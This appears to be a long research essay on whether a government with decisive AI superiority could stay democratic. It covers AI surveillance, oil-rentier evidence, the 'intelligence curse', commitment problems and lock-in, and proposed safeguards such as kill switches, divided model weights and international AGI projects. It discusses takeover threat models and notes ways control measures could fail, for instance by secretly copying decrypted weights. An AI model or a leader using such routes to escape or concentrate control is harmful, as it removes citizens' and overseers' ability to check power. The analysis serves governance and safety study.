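These findings are compatible with Beraja's, because protest can increase over time and still be less common than it would have been without the cameras. The kind of protest also matters. A village demanding unpaid wages does not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and a country can have thousands of such protests every year without any organisation that could replace the government.

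### Why AI repression makes mistakes

A government that monitors its citizens faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed threats as one that monitors its officials. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better software cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million are planning an illegal protest. A low threshold for suspicion might catch 900 of them but also flag 50,000 innocent people. A high threshold might flag only 2,000 innocent people but catch only 400 of the planners. Citizens make it harder to choose a threshold by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats.

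In their account, China's government alternates between the two errors. It tightens control at sensitive moments, provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens it. In November 2022, people protested against pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing to censor. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

This argument is persuasive about prediction, but a democratic government seldom needs prediction to find its opponents, because candidates put their names on ballots, parties publish their meetings and organisers speak at rallies. Identifying them is much easier than guessing who might rebel, and the Metropolitan Police's results suggest that cameras already do it well.

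The backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe may be stronger in a democracy, where angry people can vote against the government. This backlash protects citizens less from targeted surveillance than from indiscriminate surveillance, because a government that harassed 500 organisers would anger far fewer voters than one that harassed 50,000 bystanders.

Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI helps most where a government is becoming autocratic, though they do not think it simply favours autocracy. China built its surveillance system over decades on a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and informers, and AI added relatively little. A government without such a network can now buy much of the same ability. Their conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it mainly concerns weaker democracies in Asia. But established democracies also lack a network of informers,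 so an elected leader who wanted to watch the opposition would gain more from AI than the Chinese government has.

### Organising between elections

The surveillance deployed so far did not stop American opponents of the government from organising in 2026. They held thousands of rallies in March and won both houses of Congress in November. The surveillance may still have discouraged particular groups, such as immigrants and people who film arrests.

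A government could use surveillance to stay in power without knowing how people vote, because the secret ballot does not protect the people whose work makes an election competitive. A campaign with 100,000 supporters may depend on a few hundred organisers, donors and candidates, and on officials who tell journalists about abuses. If enough of these people decide that the risk is too great, voters may never hear about the abuses or have a strong candidate to support.

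A government could use AI surveillance to frighten its opponents without arresting anyone for their politics. Most people have broken some minor rule, and AI could search everyone's tax returns, travel and payments for violations. Officials could then choose which to pursue. Parts of such a system already exist. Tim Cushing of the technology blog Techdirt cites a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and suggest drivers for local police to stop, although the police do not suspect these drivers of any particular crime. There is no evidence that the units choose drivers for their politics. But if a government did select its critics this way, each prosecution could be legally sound, so even an AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders might comply.

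Decisive AI superiority would make such pressure harder to escape. Opponents could also use AI, to find weaknesses in the government's systems or to publicise abuses, but the government would have better models and far more computing power. Critics would also have fewer places to go. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 because a rival of the United States was willing to shelter him. A government that no other state could resist could demand that any country hand over such a person. That government could still hold elections with secret ballots and an honest count, but no opponent would be able to win them.

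## What happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes?

Surveillance could make it harder for citizens to organise against their government, but they would still have some leverage over it as long as it got most of its revenue from taxing their earnings. A government that taxes wages needs people to work, report their income and stay in the country. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing automated companies instead. Oil-producing countries are the best evidence of how that might change politics, because many of their governments already need little tax revenue from their citizens.

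### How oil money changes a government

A rentier state gets most of its money from a source such as oil rather than from taxing what its people earn. Oil suits such a state well because an oil field employs few people, cannot move abroad and often earns far more than it costs to run. Economists call this excess profit "rent". Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Libya.

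*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil revenue could keep a country from becoming democratic. People who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends its money. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, rulers became less accountable to merchants once the state had oil revenue. Rulers can also spend the money on jobs and subsidies to win support, or on repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Oil may also make a country rich without creating the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power elsewhere.

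The tax part of this theory comes largely from the history of England and France, where kings had to bargain with parliaments for money. It may not apply everywhere. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though harsh taxes had caused revolts.

### Does oil really hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared their democracy scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and past scores. When fuel exports were larger by 10% of national output, a country's score was about a third of a point lower.

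But Ross reported in a footnote that the link disappeared when he compared each country only with its own past, to allow for lasting differences between countries. This method discards a lot of evidence, however, such as the fact that Saudi Arabia has had oil and no democracy throughout.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back to 1800. They found no sign of a political "resource curse", the idea that wealth from oil or minerals hinders democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, only eight seemed to fit that pattern.

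Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Most oil countries became somewhat more democratic, but other countries became much more so. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found no clear resource curse before the 1970s and a strong one from about 1980. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

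Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments seldom received the oil profits before the 1970s, when a few foreign companies controlled most of the trade. Oil-producing countries then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms. One study puts the governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this caused the change. Their estimate of the effect also depends heavily on the year they choose as the start of the new period. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they choose 1980, but by 4.7 points if they choose 1984.

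Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia. Even the Gulf evidence may be misleading. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith point out that oil helped determine which small Gulf monarchies became independent countries, so similar monarchies without oil are missing from the data. After correcting for this, they found that oil had a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies.

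Most published studies still find some kind of resource curse, according to Ross's survey *Politics of the resource curse*. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) also finds that governments become more democratic as their oil production falls, as the theory predicts. Oil money has probably helped some dictators stay in power, but the evidence that it does so everywhere is weak.

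### Countries that were democracies first

Most of this research is about why dictatorships last, but the winner here would already be a democracy when the money arrived. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) looked at both kinds of government in 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. If an autocracy gets 5% of its national output from oil and minerals and has a 5% chance of being a democracy the next year, doubling its reliance on resources lowers that chance to 3.8%. The study found no appreciable effect on the survival of democracies.

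That result contradicts Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, and Treisman's finding in one database that oil and gas income made breakdown more likely. It also has a serious limitation, because every country that got at least a quarter of its output from these resources, on average, was an autocracy. The estimate for a democracy that relied on them so heavily therefore comes from the statistical model, not from a real example.

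If Wiens and colleagues are right, resource money does more to keep dictatorships in place than to topple democracies. AI revenue could work the same way. Suppose an elected leader with decisive AI superiority dismantled democracy for ordinary political reasons, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary. AI revenue would not have caused the breakdown, but it could make the resulting dictatorship much harder to remove.

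**Norway** is the most encouraging case. When it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, it had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years and already had capable officials, little corruption and a critical press. The government invests its oil income abroad through a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person, and aims to spend only about the fund's expected yearly return. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on their earnings, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a democracy stops needing taxpayers.

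**Venezuela** had exported oil for decades when democracy replaced a military government in 1958. Political scientist Terry Lynn Karl considers oil the most important factor in creating the conditions for that change. The main parties agreed to share power, and oil money helped them satisfy many groups at once. Coups ended democracy in much of South America in the 1960s and 1970s, but not in Venezuela. Dunning's *Crude Democracy* describes how Venezuela's democracy became less stable when oil revenue fell sharply in the 1980s.

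Oil prices recovered after Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. He dismissed about 18,000 employees of Venezuela's state oil company after a strike and spent much of the company's income on social programmes outside the normal budget. Oil money that had once supported competing parties now helped one leader. American forces removed his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026 (Kaire, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, 2026), but no other country could remove the leader of a state with decisive AI superiority this way.

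**Botswana** became independent in 1966 and discovered diamonds the next year. By 1995 its mineral exports were worth 35% of national output, the highest share of any country on Ross's list. It held regular elections, but the same party won all of them for 58 years. Some researchers refused to call it a democracy because nobody knew whether the party would leave office if it lost. Mineral money may have helped the party stay in power, but voters removed it in 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, and it handed over power peacefully.

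Dunning explains why resource wealth can either endanger or steady a democracy. Suppose that a rich minority is able to stage a coup. In a simplified version of Dunning's model, the coup is worthwhile for them if

r + t > φ.

Here r is the oil money they would capture, t is the tax they would avoid, and φ is their expected loss from the coup, including the risk of prison. Oil increases r, which makes a coup more tempting. But it also lets the poorer majority pay for public services while taxing the rich less, which reduces t. Dunning expects this lower tax burden to matter most where private wealth is very unequal, as in much of Latin America, and where the country does not depend too heavily on oil.

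### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to many countries what oil did to the worst-governed rentier states, an effect they call the "intelligence curse". In their account, governments pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens bring in more tax, and companies treat skilled employees well because they need them. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, governments and companies would both have less reason to invest in people.

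Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil eventually runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to educate people for other work, but AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about taxes. As AI systems produced more of a country's output, they would generate more of its tax revenue, and the government would lose a reason to care about its citizens' skills and opinions. It would also lose less by taking away their liberties. Nobody would need to plan this or seize power. Elections could continue while the main decisions depended less and less on what voters wanted.

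Governments that need little from their people do not always neglect them. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 of every 1,000 infants still died in 2010. One explanation is that Oman's rulers faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. If so, they were generous because they feared revolt, and automated police and soldiers could remove that fear.

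Drago and Laine also acknowledge that countries which were already fairly democratic mostly avoided the political harm from oil. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their evidence therefore gives more reason for hope about an established democracy than about a dictatorship.

### What would happen to American tax revenue?

The United States is far from being a rentier state. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Of this, 51% came from individual income taxes, 33% from the payroll taxes that fund pensions and health care, and 9% from taxes on corporate profits.

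Some income tax comes from dividends, capital gains and pensions rather than work. If 70% of income tax comes from work, taxes on work raised about $3.6 trillion. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at about 60%, roughly where it has been for a century. If that share fell to 30%, with output and tax rates unchanged, taxes on work would raise $1.8 trillion.

The owners of capital would receive the income that workers had lost. But on these assumptions they now pay about 10% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20% for workers, so the government would recover only about half of the missing money. The table shows this case, and another in which the government raises taxes on capital to replace all of it:

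| Source of revenue | 2025 | Labour's share halves, tax rates unchanged | Labour's share halves, revenue restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $3.6 trillion (69%) | $1.8 trillion (41%) | $1.8 trillion (34%) |
| Profits and other income | $1.2 trillion (24%) | $2.2 trillion (50%) | $3.1 trillion (58%) |
| Tariffs and other sources | $0.4 trillion (7%) | $0.4 trillion (9%) | $0.4 trillion (7%) |
| Total | $5.2 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

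To restore its revenue, the government would have to raise the average tax on capital income from about 10% to 15%. Workers would then provide about a third of its revenue. By this measure, it would depend on its people much less than Norway's government does but somewhat more than Saudi Arabia's, which has received about 75% of its revenue from oil.

The government could instead try to get more from workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output:

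(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, halving labour's share from 60% to 30% lowers the maximum revenue from 37.5% of output to 23%. Federal taxes on work now raise about 12% of output, so the government could keep collecting that much by doubling workers' tax rates, but not if labour's share fell close to zero.

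These figures assume that output stays the same. If AI also doubled output, workers would earn as much in total as before, and the government would still collect $3.6 trillion from them. That would be a smaller share of its revenue, but no government could easily do without it. A country would come closest to being a rentier state if AI made most work worthless, because total wages would then collapse however much the economy grew.

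### Who would control the profits?

Oil money in a rentier state usually goes straight to the government, but AI profits would go first to companies. That arrangement is closer to the oil industry before the 1970s, a period for which Andersen and Ross found no clear resource curse. The government would not gain much independence from its citizens' taxes until it took a large share of the AI profits.

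Until then, the government might come to depend on the AI companies' owners. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers share power with people who can withhold revenue, for example by moving a business abroad. Big technology companies are good at withholding revenue. Irwin and colleagues describe how they transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. A government that got most of its money from five AI companies would have good reason to listen to their owners and less reason to listen to 160 million workers.

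American states rich in oil and coal are a useful comparison because private companies own most of the industry there. A 2008 study by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe, which Smith and Waldner summarise, used data going back to the late 1920s and linked oil and coal wealth to lower state taxes and less competitive elections for governor. These states remained democratic, but federal courts and the national constitution limited what their governors could do, whereas a dominant country would have no such authority above it.

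Decisive AI superiority would also change the balance between the government and the owners. The government could force other countries to stop sheltering profits. It could take over the companies, as many oil states did in the 1970s, or make them depend on its favour. Kaire suggests that China's AI companies may be producing a new elite that owes its success to Xi Jinping and could support him against older factions. He is unsure how far this has gone, and his theory is about dictatorships. But an elected leader who controlled large contracts and access to chips could also gain wealthy supporters.

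Oil made some democracies more stable because voters could spend the oil money instead of taxing private fortunes. They would not have that option if AI profits made up most of the economy and belonged to a few people. Voters without wages would have to tax those people heavily, which would increase t in Dunning's model. Control of the state would also be worth far more, which would increase r, and obedient machines could make a coup less risky, which would reduce φ. In the model, all three changes make a coup more attractive.

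But citizens would still have the vote, which most people in rentier states never had. A majority who had lost their wages would have strong reason to elect a party that promised them a share of AI profits. Retired people show that voters can be powerful without being economically useful. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are afraid to cut their pensions. But retired people live alongside workers, soldiers and officials whom the government does need, and many of these expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if the government needed almost none of them.

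The speed of the change could matter as much as its size. Norway had decades to decide how to manage its oil money, and its other industries kept operating. AI might replace most work within a few years, before legislatures passed laws to tax and share its profits. Even the richest oil states still need workers and soldiers, many of them foreign, just as Rome still needed soldiers after it stopped taxing its citizens' property.

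### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count to bill customers. With a 10% tax, a customer who bought $100 of AI services would pay another $10 in tax. The companies that run the data centres would check how many tokens each AI company had sold. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, so companies could not avoid it by moving their profits.

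One problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on that use, even though such automation would reduce income tax revenue. Irwin and colleagues recognise that countries that lead in AI might also block such taxes abroad. A country with decisive AI superiority could do this easily and keep the revenue for itself.

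The larger problem is that a token tax would replace the government's lost revenue without restoring its dependence on citizens. The tax would help pay for schools and pensions, but a government funded by it would have no more reason to fear a taxpayers' revolt than one funded by oil. Irwin and colleagues, however, argue that legislators should pass such taxes early, before governments lose their reasons to look after their people.

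Giving citizens a direct stake in AI wealth might protect them better, because they would notice at once if a government took it away. Alaska similarly shares its oil wealth. It has put part of its oil income into a permanent fund since 1976, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from it, often between $1,000 and $2,000. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But Alaska's constitution protects only the money in the fund, not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

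A country could go further and give every citizen shares in AI companies or in a national fund that owned them. People would have an income that did not depend on work or on each year's budget. They would still lack the power that workers get from being able to strike or emigrate, because owning shares would not let them shut down a data centre. Shares with voting rights would give citizens some of this power back, since together they could choose the companies' directors. A government that controlled the police could still ignore those votes or confiscate the shares, so citizens would need to receive them while courts and elections could still protect their rights as shareholders.

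## Is being a democracy a lasting reason to be trusted with dominance?

Votes and court rulings, like shares in AI companies, protect citizens only while the government respects them. Many people who want the United States to win the AI race expect its government to keep doing so because the country is a democracy.

### The case for trusting a democratic winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to make every existing army obsolete. In "IV. The Project", he argued that the American government should control superintelligence because courts, laws, shared norms and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained that government for hundreds of years. He contrasted this record with the special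 governance structures of AI companies, which he said collapsed at their first test. He added that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner wanted checks beyond those that existing institutions provide. Congress had known nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He also wanted allied democracies to take part, partly as a further check.

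Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more modest case. Anthropic hopes for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models, which the United States and its allies could secure by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Whoever leads will shape the rules for AI, and Anthropic thinks elected governments should have that responsibility. A comfortable lead would also leave more time for safety testing. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

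This case is strongest when it compares a democracy with a dictatorship, since a dictatorship that won would be undemocratic from the start. Elsewhere in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel. Anthropic notes that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to enforce their rule, and that AI may remove this need.

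But with AI, elected leaders could also do without human enforcers, including the generals Aschenbrenner lists as a check. The long record of American institutions is good evidence about a state run by people, but much weaker evidence about an automated one. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because a president can't use them to read the opposition's messages, arrest a judge or run a ministry, and he could use AI for all of these.

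### Powerful AI abroad, limits at home

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this objection. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He still wants to arm democracies because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

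He argues that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he would allow them under close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He mainly fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

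These limits are sensible, but a government would have to keep observing them after it had gained AI superiority. Amodei supports new laws and possibly a constitutional amendment, which would make the limits harder to remove. Enforcing them would still depend on courts and officials whom the executive could not ignore.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* against racing to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, a premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The few people who controlled it, whether in a company, a government project or the security services, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. A race would make this worse, because the winner would have built the system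 quickly, in secret and without public debate.

Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't fully support their conclusion that an American victory would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy. It succeeds only if a small group could run the AI without the many helpers that a coup normally needs. Whether a small group could do this depends on how the government organises the project, which it can still decide.

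### Two grounds for trust

A government may deserve trust because of what it is like now, or because its leaders would lose too much if it changed. Someone who lends money to an honest friend relies on the friend's honesty. A bank that can take the borrower's house if the loan isn't repaid doesn't need to know whether the borrower will still be honest in twenty years.

Being a democracy is evidence that a country's leaders are willing to give up power and would find it hard to cling to it. Voters chose them, and they probably accept that they can lose. They would also face judges, soldiers, taxpayers and foreign governments if they tried to stay in power illegally. The same leaders and laws would still be in place on the day the country gained decisive AI superiority. But a country's character can change quickly, as the American decline in 2025 showed, and ending democracy could become much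 easier.

### Why a promise made before victory may not hold

Leaders could promise in advance to keep sharing power, but this creates a commitment problem. People may not believe the promise if the leaders will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop them.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, used this problem to explain why two countries may fight even when both would prefer a deal. A country that is growing stronger can promise to make only modest demands in future. Once it is stronger, though, it will be able to demand more, and no world government can hold it to its word. In Fearon's model, the other country does better to attack now if

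δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here w₁ is the rising country's chance of winning a war today and w₂ is its chance later. The other country's cost of fighting is c, and δ is the weight both countries put on each period compared with the one before. If δ is 0.9 and the rising country's chance will grow from 50% to 60%, the other country should attack unless war would cost it more than four periods' control of everything in dispute. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it understands its rival and has no fear of invasion.

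Powell (2006) traces this and two other commitment problems in Fearon's article to the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A country close to superintelligence would cause such a shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk that rivals would attack before that country reached superintelligence.

Fearon's reasoning about countries also applies within a country. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?*, asks why political opponents do not bargain their way to the best arrangement for everyone, as private parties often can. Private parties can sign a contract and go to court if someone breaks it, but a ruler's promise to citizens lacks this protection because whoever controls the state also controls the means of enforcing the promise.

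Suppose that a leader who breaks a promise to share power gains G if he gets away with it and loses L if someone stops him, and that the chance of someone stopping him is s. Breaking the promise pays when

(1 − s)G > sL.

If G and L are equal, the leader can expect to gain from breaking his promise whenever s is below 50%. If AI reduced s to 1%, he would have a self-interested reason to keep it only if he stood to lose more than 99 times as much from failure as he would gain from success. A leader who valued democracy for its own sake might keep the promise anyway, but every later leader would face the same temptation.

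Small improvements in enforcement may not help much. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory test of such bargains, in which only large improvements in people's ability to commit significantly increased the total gains. People also cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could hardly commit at all, so some promises hold without enforcement. But these games were for modest sums, and a leader with decisive AI superiority would have far more to gain by cheating.

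### How small risks add up

Suppose that a democracy has the same chance p of breaking down each year. The chance that it breaks down at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If a democracy has a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year, about the rate Svolik estimated for older democracies, its chance of breaking down is 2% over a four-year presidential term but 39% over a century. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance over a century is 10%.

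A breakdown does less harm if the country recovers. If r is the yearly chance that an undemocratic country becomes democratic again, the share of time it spends undemocratic in the long run is

p / (p + r).

With p at 0.5% and r at 5%, that share is 9%, and each undemocratic period lasts 20 years on average. If r is zero, the share tends to 100%, because the country eventually breaks down and never recovers. The table shows the chance that a country that starts as a democracy is undemocratic at a given date:

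| Yearly risk of breakdown | Yearly chance of recovery | After 100 years | After 500 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10% | 39% | 100% |

AI may therefore matter more by blocking recovery than by causing breakdown. Doubling the yearly risk of breakdown raises the chance that the country is not a democracy after a century from 9% to 17%, but ending recovery raises it to 39%. For roughly the first 30 years, however, doubling the risk does more harm. A country that became five times less likely to break down but could never recover would be about as safe as the country in the first row for a century and much less safe after that.

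These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate for a country with decisive AI superiority. Treisman's estimate for a country like the United States was far below 0.5%, though it depends on the old protections still working. The formulas also use the same rates for every country and every year. If half of such democracies had a yearly risk of breakdown of 1% and the other half 0.01%, 32% would break down within a century, compared with 40% if they all had the average risk.

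The same arithmetic supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. Neither kind of winner is safe, but a democratic one is still much better than a dictatorial one. With a yearly risk of 0.5% and no recovery, a democratic winner would on average spend about 21 of its first 100 years undemocratic, while a dictatorship that won and never changed would spend all 100.

### Could the loss become permanent?

Whether r could fall to zero depends on what has ended undemocratic governments so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values among past sources of instability. It considers how an institution run with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work people can, could preserve its aims, carry them out and prevent disruption.

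Decisive AI superiority could protect a ruler from foreign intervention, and obedient machines could protect him from revolt, but his death would be harder to deal with. After Francisco Franco died in 1975, the king he had chosen and reformers from his own government led Spain to democracy within three years. A ruler could order AI systems to keep enforcing his laws after his death, but his successors might be able to change those orders, or might disagree about who should give them.

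In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI-enforced institutions, or a global concentration of power, could have extremely long-lasting effects. He thinks such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes, but says in a summary for Forethought that he isn't very confident of this. A recovery rate close to zero is therefore a possibility to guard against rather than a forecast. Even at a rate of 0.5% a year, a lost democracy would take 200 years on average to recover.

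### Safeguards before the lead is decisive

If a promise binds only while someone can enforce it, the time to create safeguards is before one government gains dominance. Before then, legislators could refuse to fund the project, companies could withhold their technology, and soldiers could object.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a national programme, acknowledges that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. It recommends controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. The nuclear system is good at stopping a rogue officer, but an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Controls on superintelligence would have to work differently to stop a president.

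*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors and detailed plans for emergencies, including power grabs from within. These plans could speed up resistance. They would be useless if whoever seized power also commanded the auditors and the AI systems, so people outside the project would need the authority and the practical means to stop it.

In Fearon's model, a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength. A president could likewise give Congress or the courts physical control over part of the computing power that the project needs, before the AI became strong enough to do without it. That would be a more reliable safeguard than a promise to consult them, because it would be harder to take back.

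The objections to this are serious. Anyone who can shut down a data centre becomes a target for spies and blackmail, and a government in a close race will be reluctant to accept delays. Early safeguards may also be badly designed, and safeguards strong enough to bind a bad government may prevent a good one from correcting a mistake.

### Several companies or one project

Another approach is to avoid putting all the most advanced AI in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. A single project could have audits, market access and limits on its powers, but the government could reverse these policies. Rival projects limit one another because they compete to survive. They also have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it.

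This is a good argument for competition, although Forethought's researchers are very uncertain whether a single project would be worse overall. Competing companies might neglect safety to get ahead, and each would have secrets that a rival country could steal. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI became, in effect, a world government, it would be better for governments to lead that project. Corporate boards are not designed to control political power, and companies can check one another only if AI improves gradually enough that none pulls far ahead.

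Competition between companies does little to restrain a president. Other branches of government would need their own advanced AI to do that. For instance, Congress could use it to examine what the executive's systems were doing, but only if the executive could not cut off Congress's access.

### A shared international project

Democracies could instead build AGI together, so that no single country controlled it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also by MacAskill, proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to train the most advanced models only through the project or with its approval.

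The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or whom it should obey, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founding countries. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders.

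The advantage is that democracies do not all weaken at once. If each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of having an authoritarian government at some future date, the chance that five or more did would be less than one in 1,000. The chances are not independent, since an economic crisis or a political movement can spread across borders. But between 2016 and 2025, democracy declined sharply in the United States while hardly changing in Canada and Japan.

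The American majority removes much of this protection in ordinary decisions, so most of it would have to come from physical controls and the other founders' consent. MacAskill gives the United States such a large share because he thinks it would not join otherwise. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop the country from taking over the data centres once AGI exists, but they might not be enough. To use a model, the project has to decrypt its weights, and a government that secretly copied them at that point would no longer need its partners.

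MacAskill's model is Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes and accepted a smaller share under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites do. Intelsat's other members could also threaten to build their own satellites. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow the permanent arrangements to be settled as late as five years after AGI, when the United States might have little reason to compromise.

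The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner offers as a model, shows how this can go wrong. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. But in 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with foreign countries, and by 1948 Britain had lost its right to be consulted. The United States remained a democracy throughout. Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, but a junior partner could not catch up this way with a country that had decisive AI superiority.

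### Agreeing not to race

Katzke and Futerman would rather nobody won the race to superintelligence. They argue that it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

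The result depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If a lone winner got 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning is unattractive partly because it could destroy the winner's democracy. That risk gives American voters a reason for restraint, but it would not worry China's leaders, who might be more concerned about war, losing control of the AI, or losing power to whoever ran their own project.

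Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project by its energy use, supply chains and buildings, and could tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI. Inspectors would find this harder if developers learned to build superintelligence with much less computing power. But a treaty made before anyone has won, unlike a promise by the winner, lets each side respond if it finds out in time that the other has broken it.
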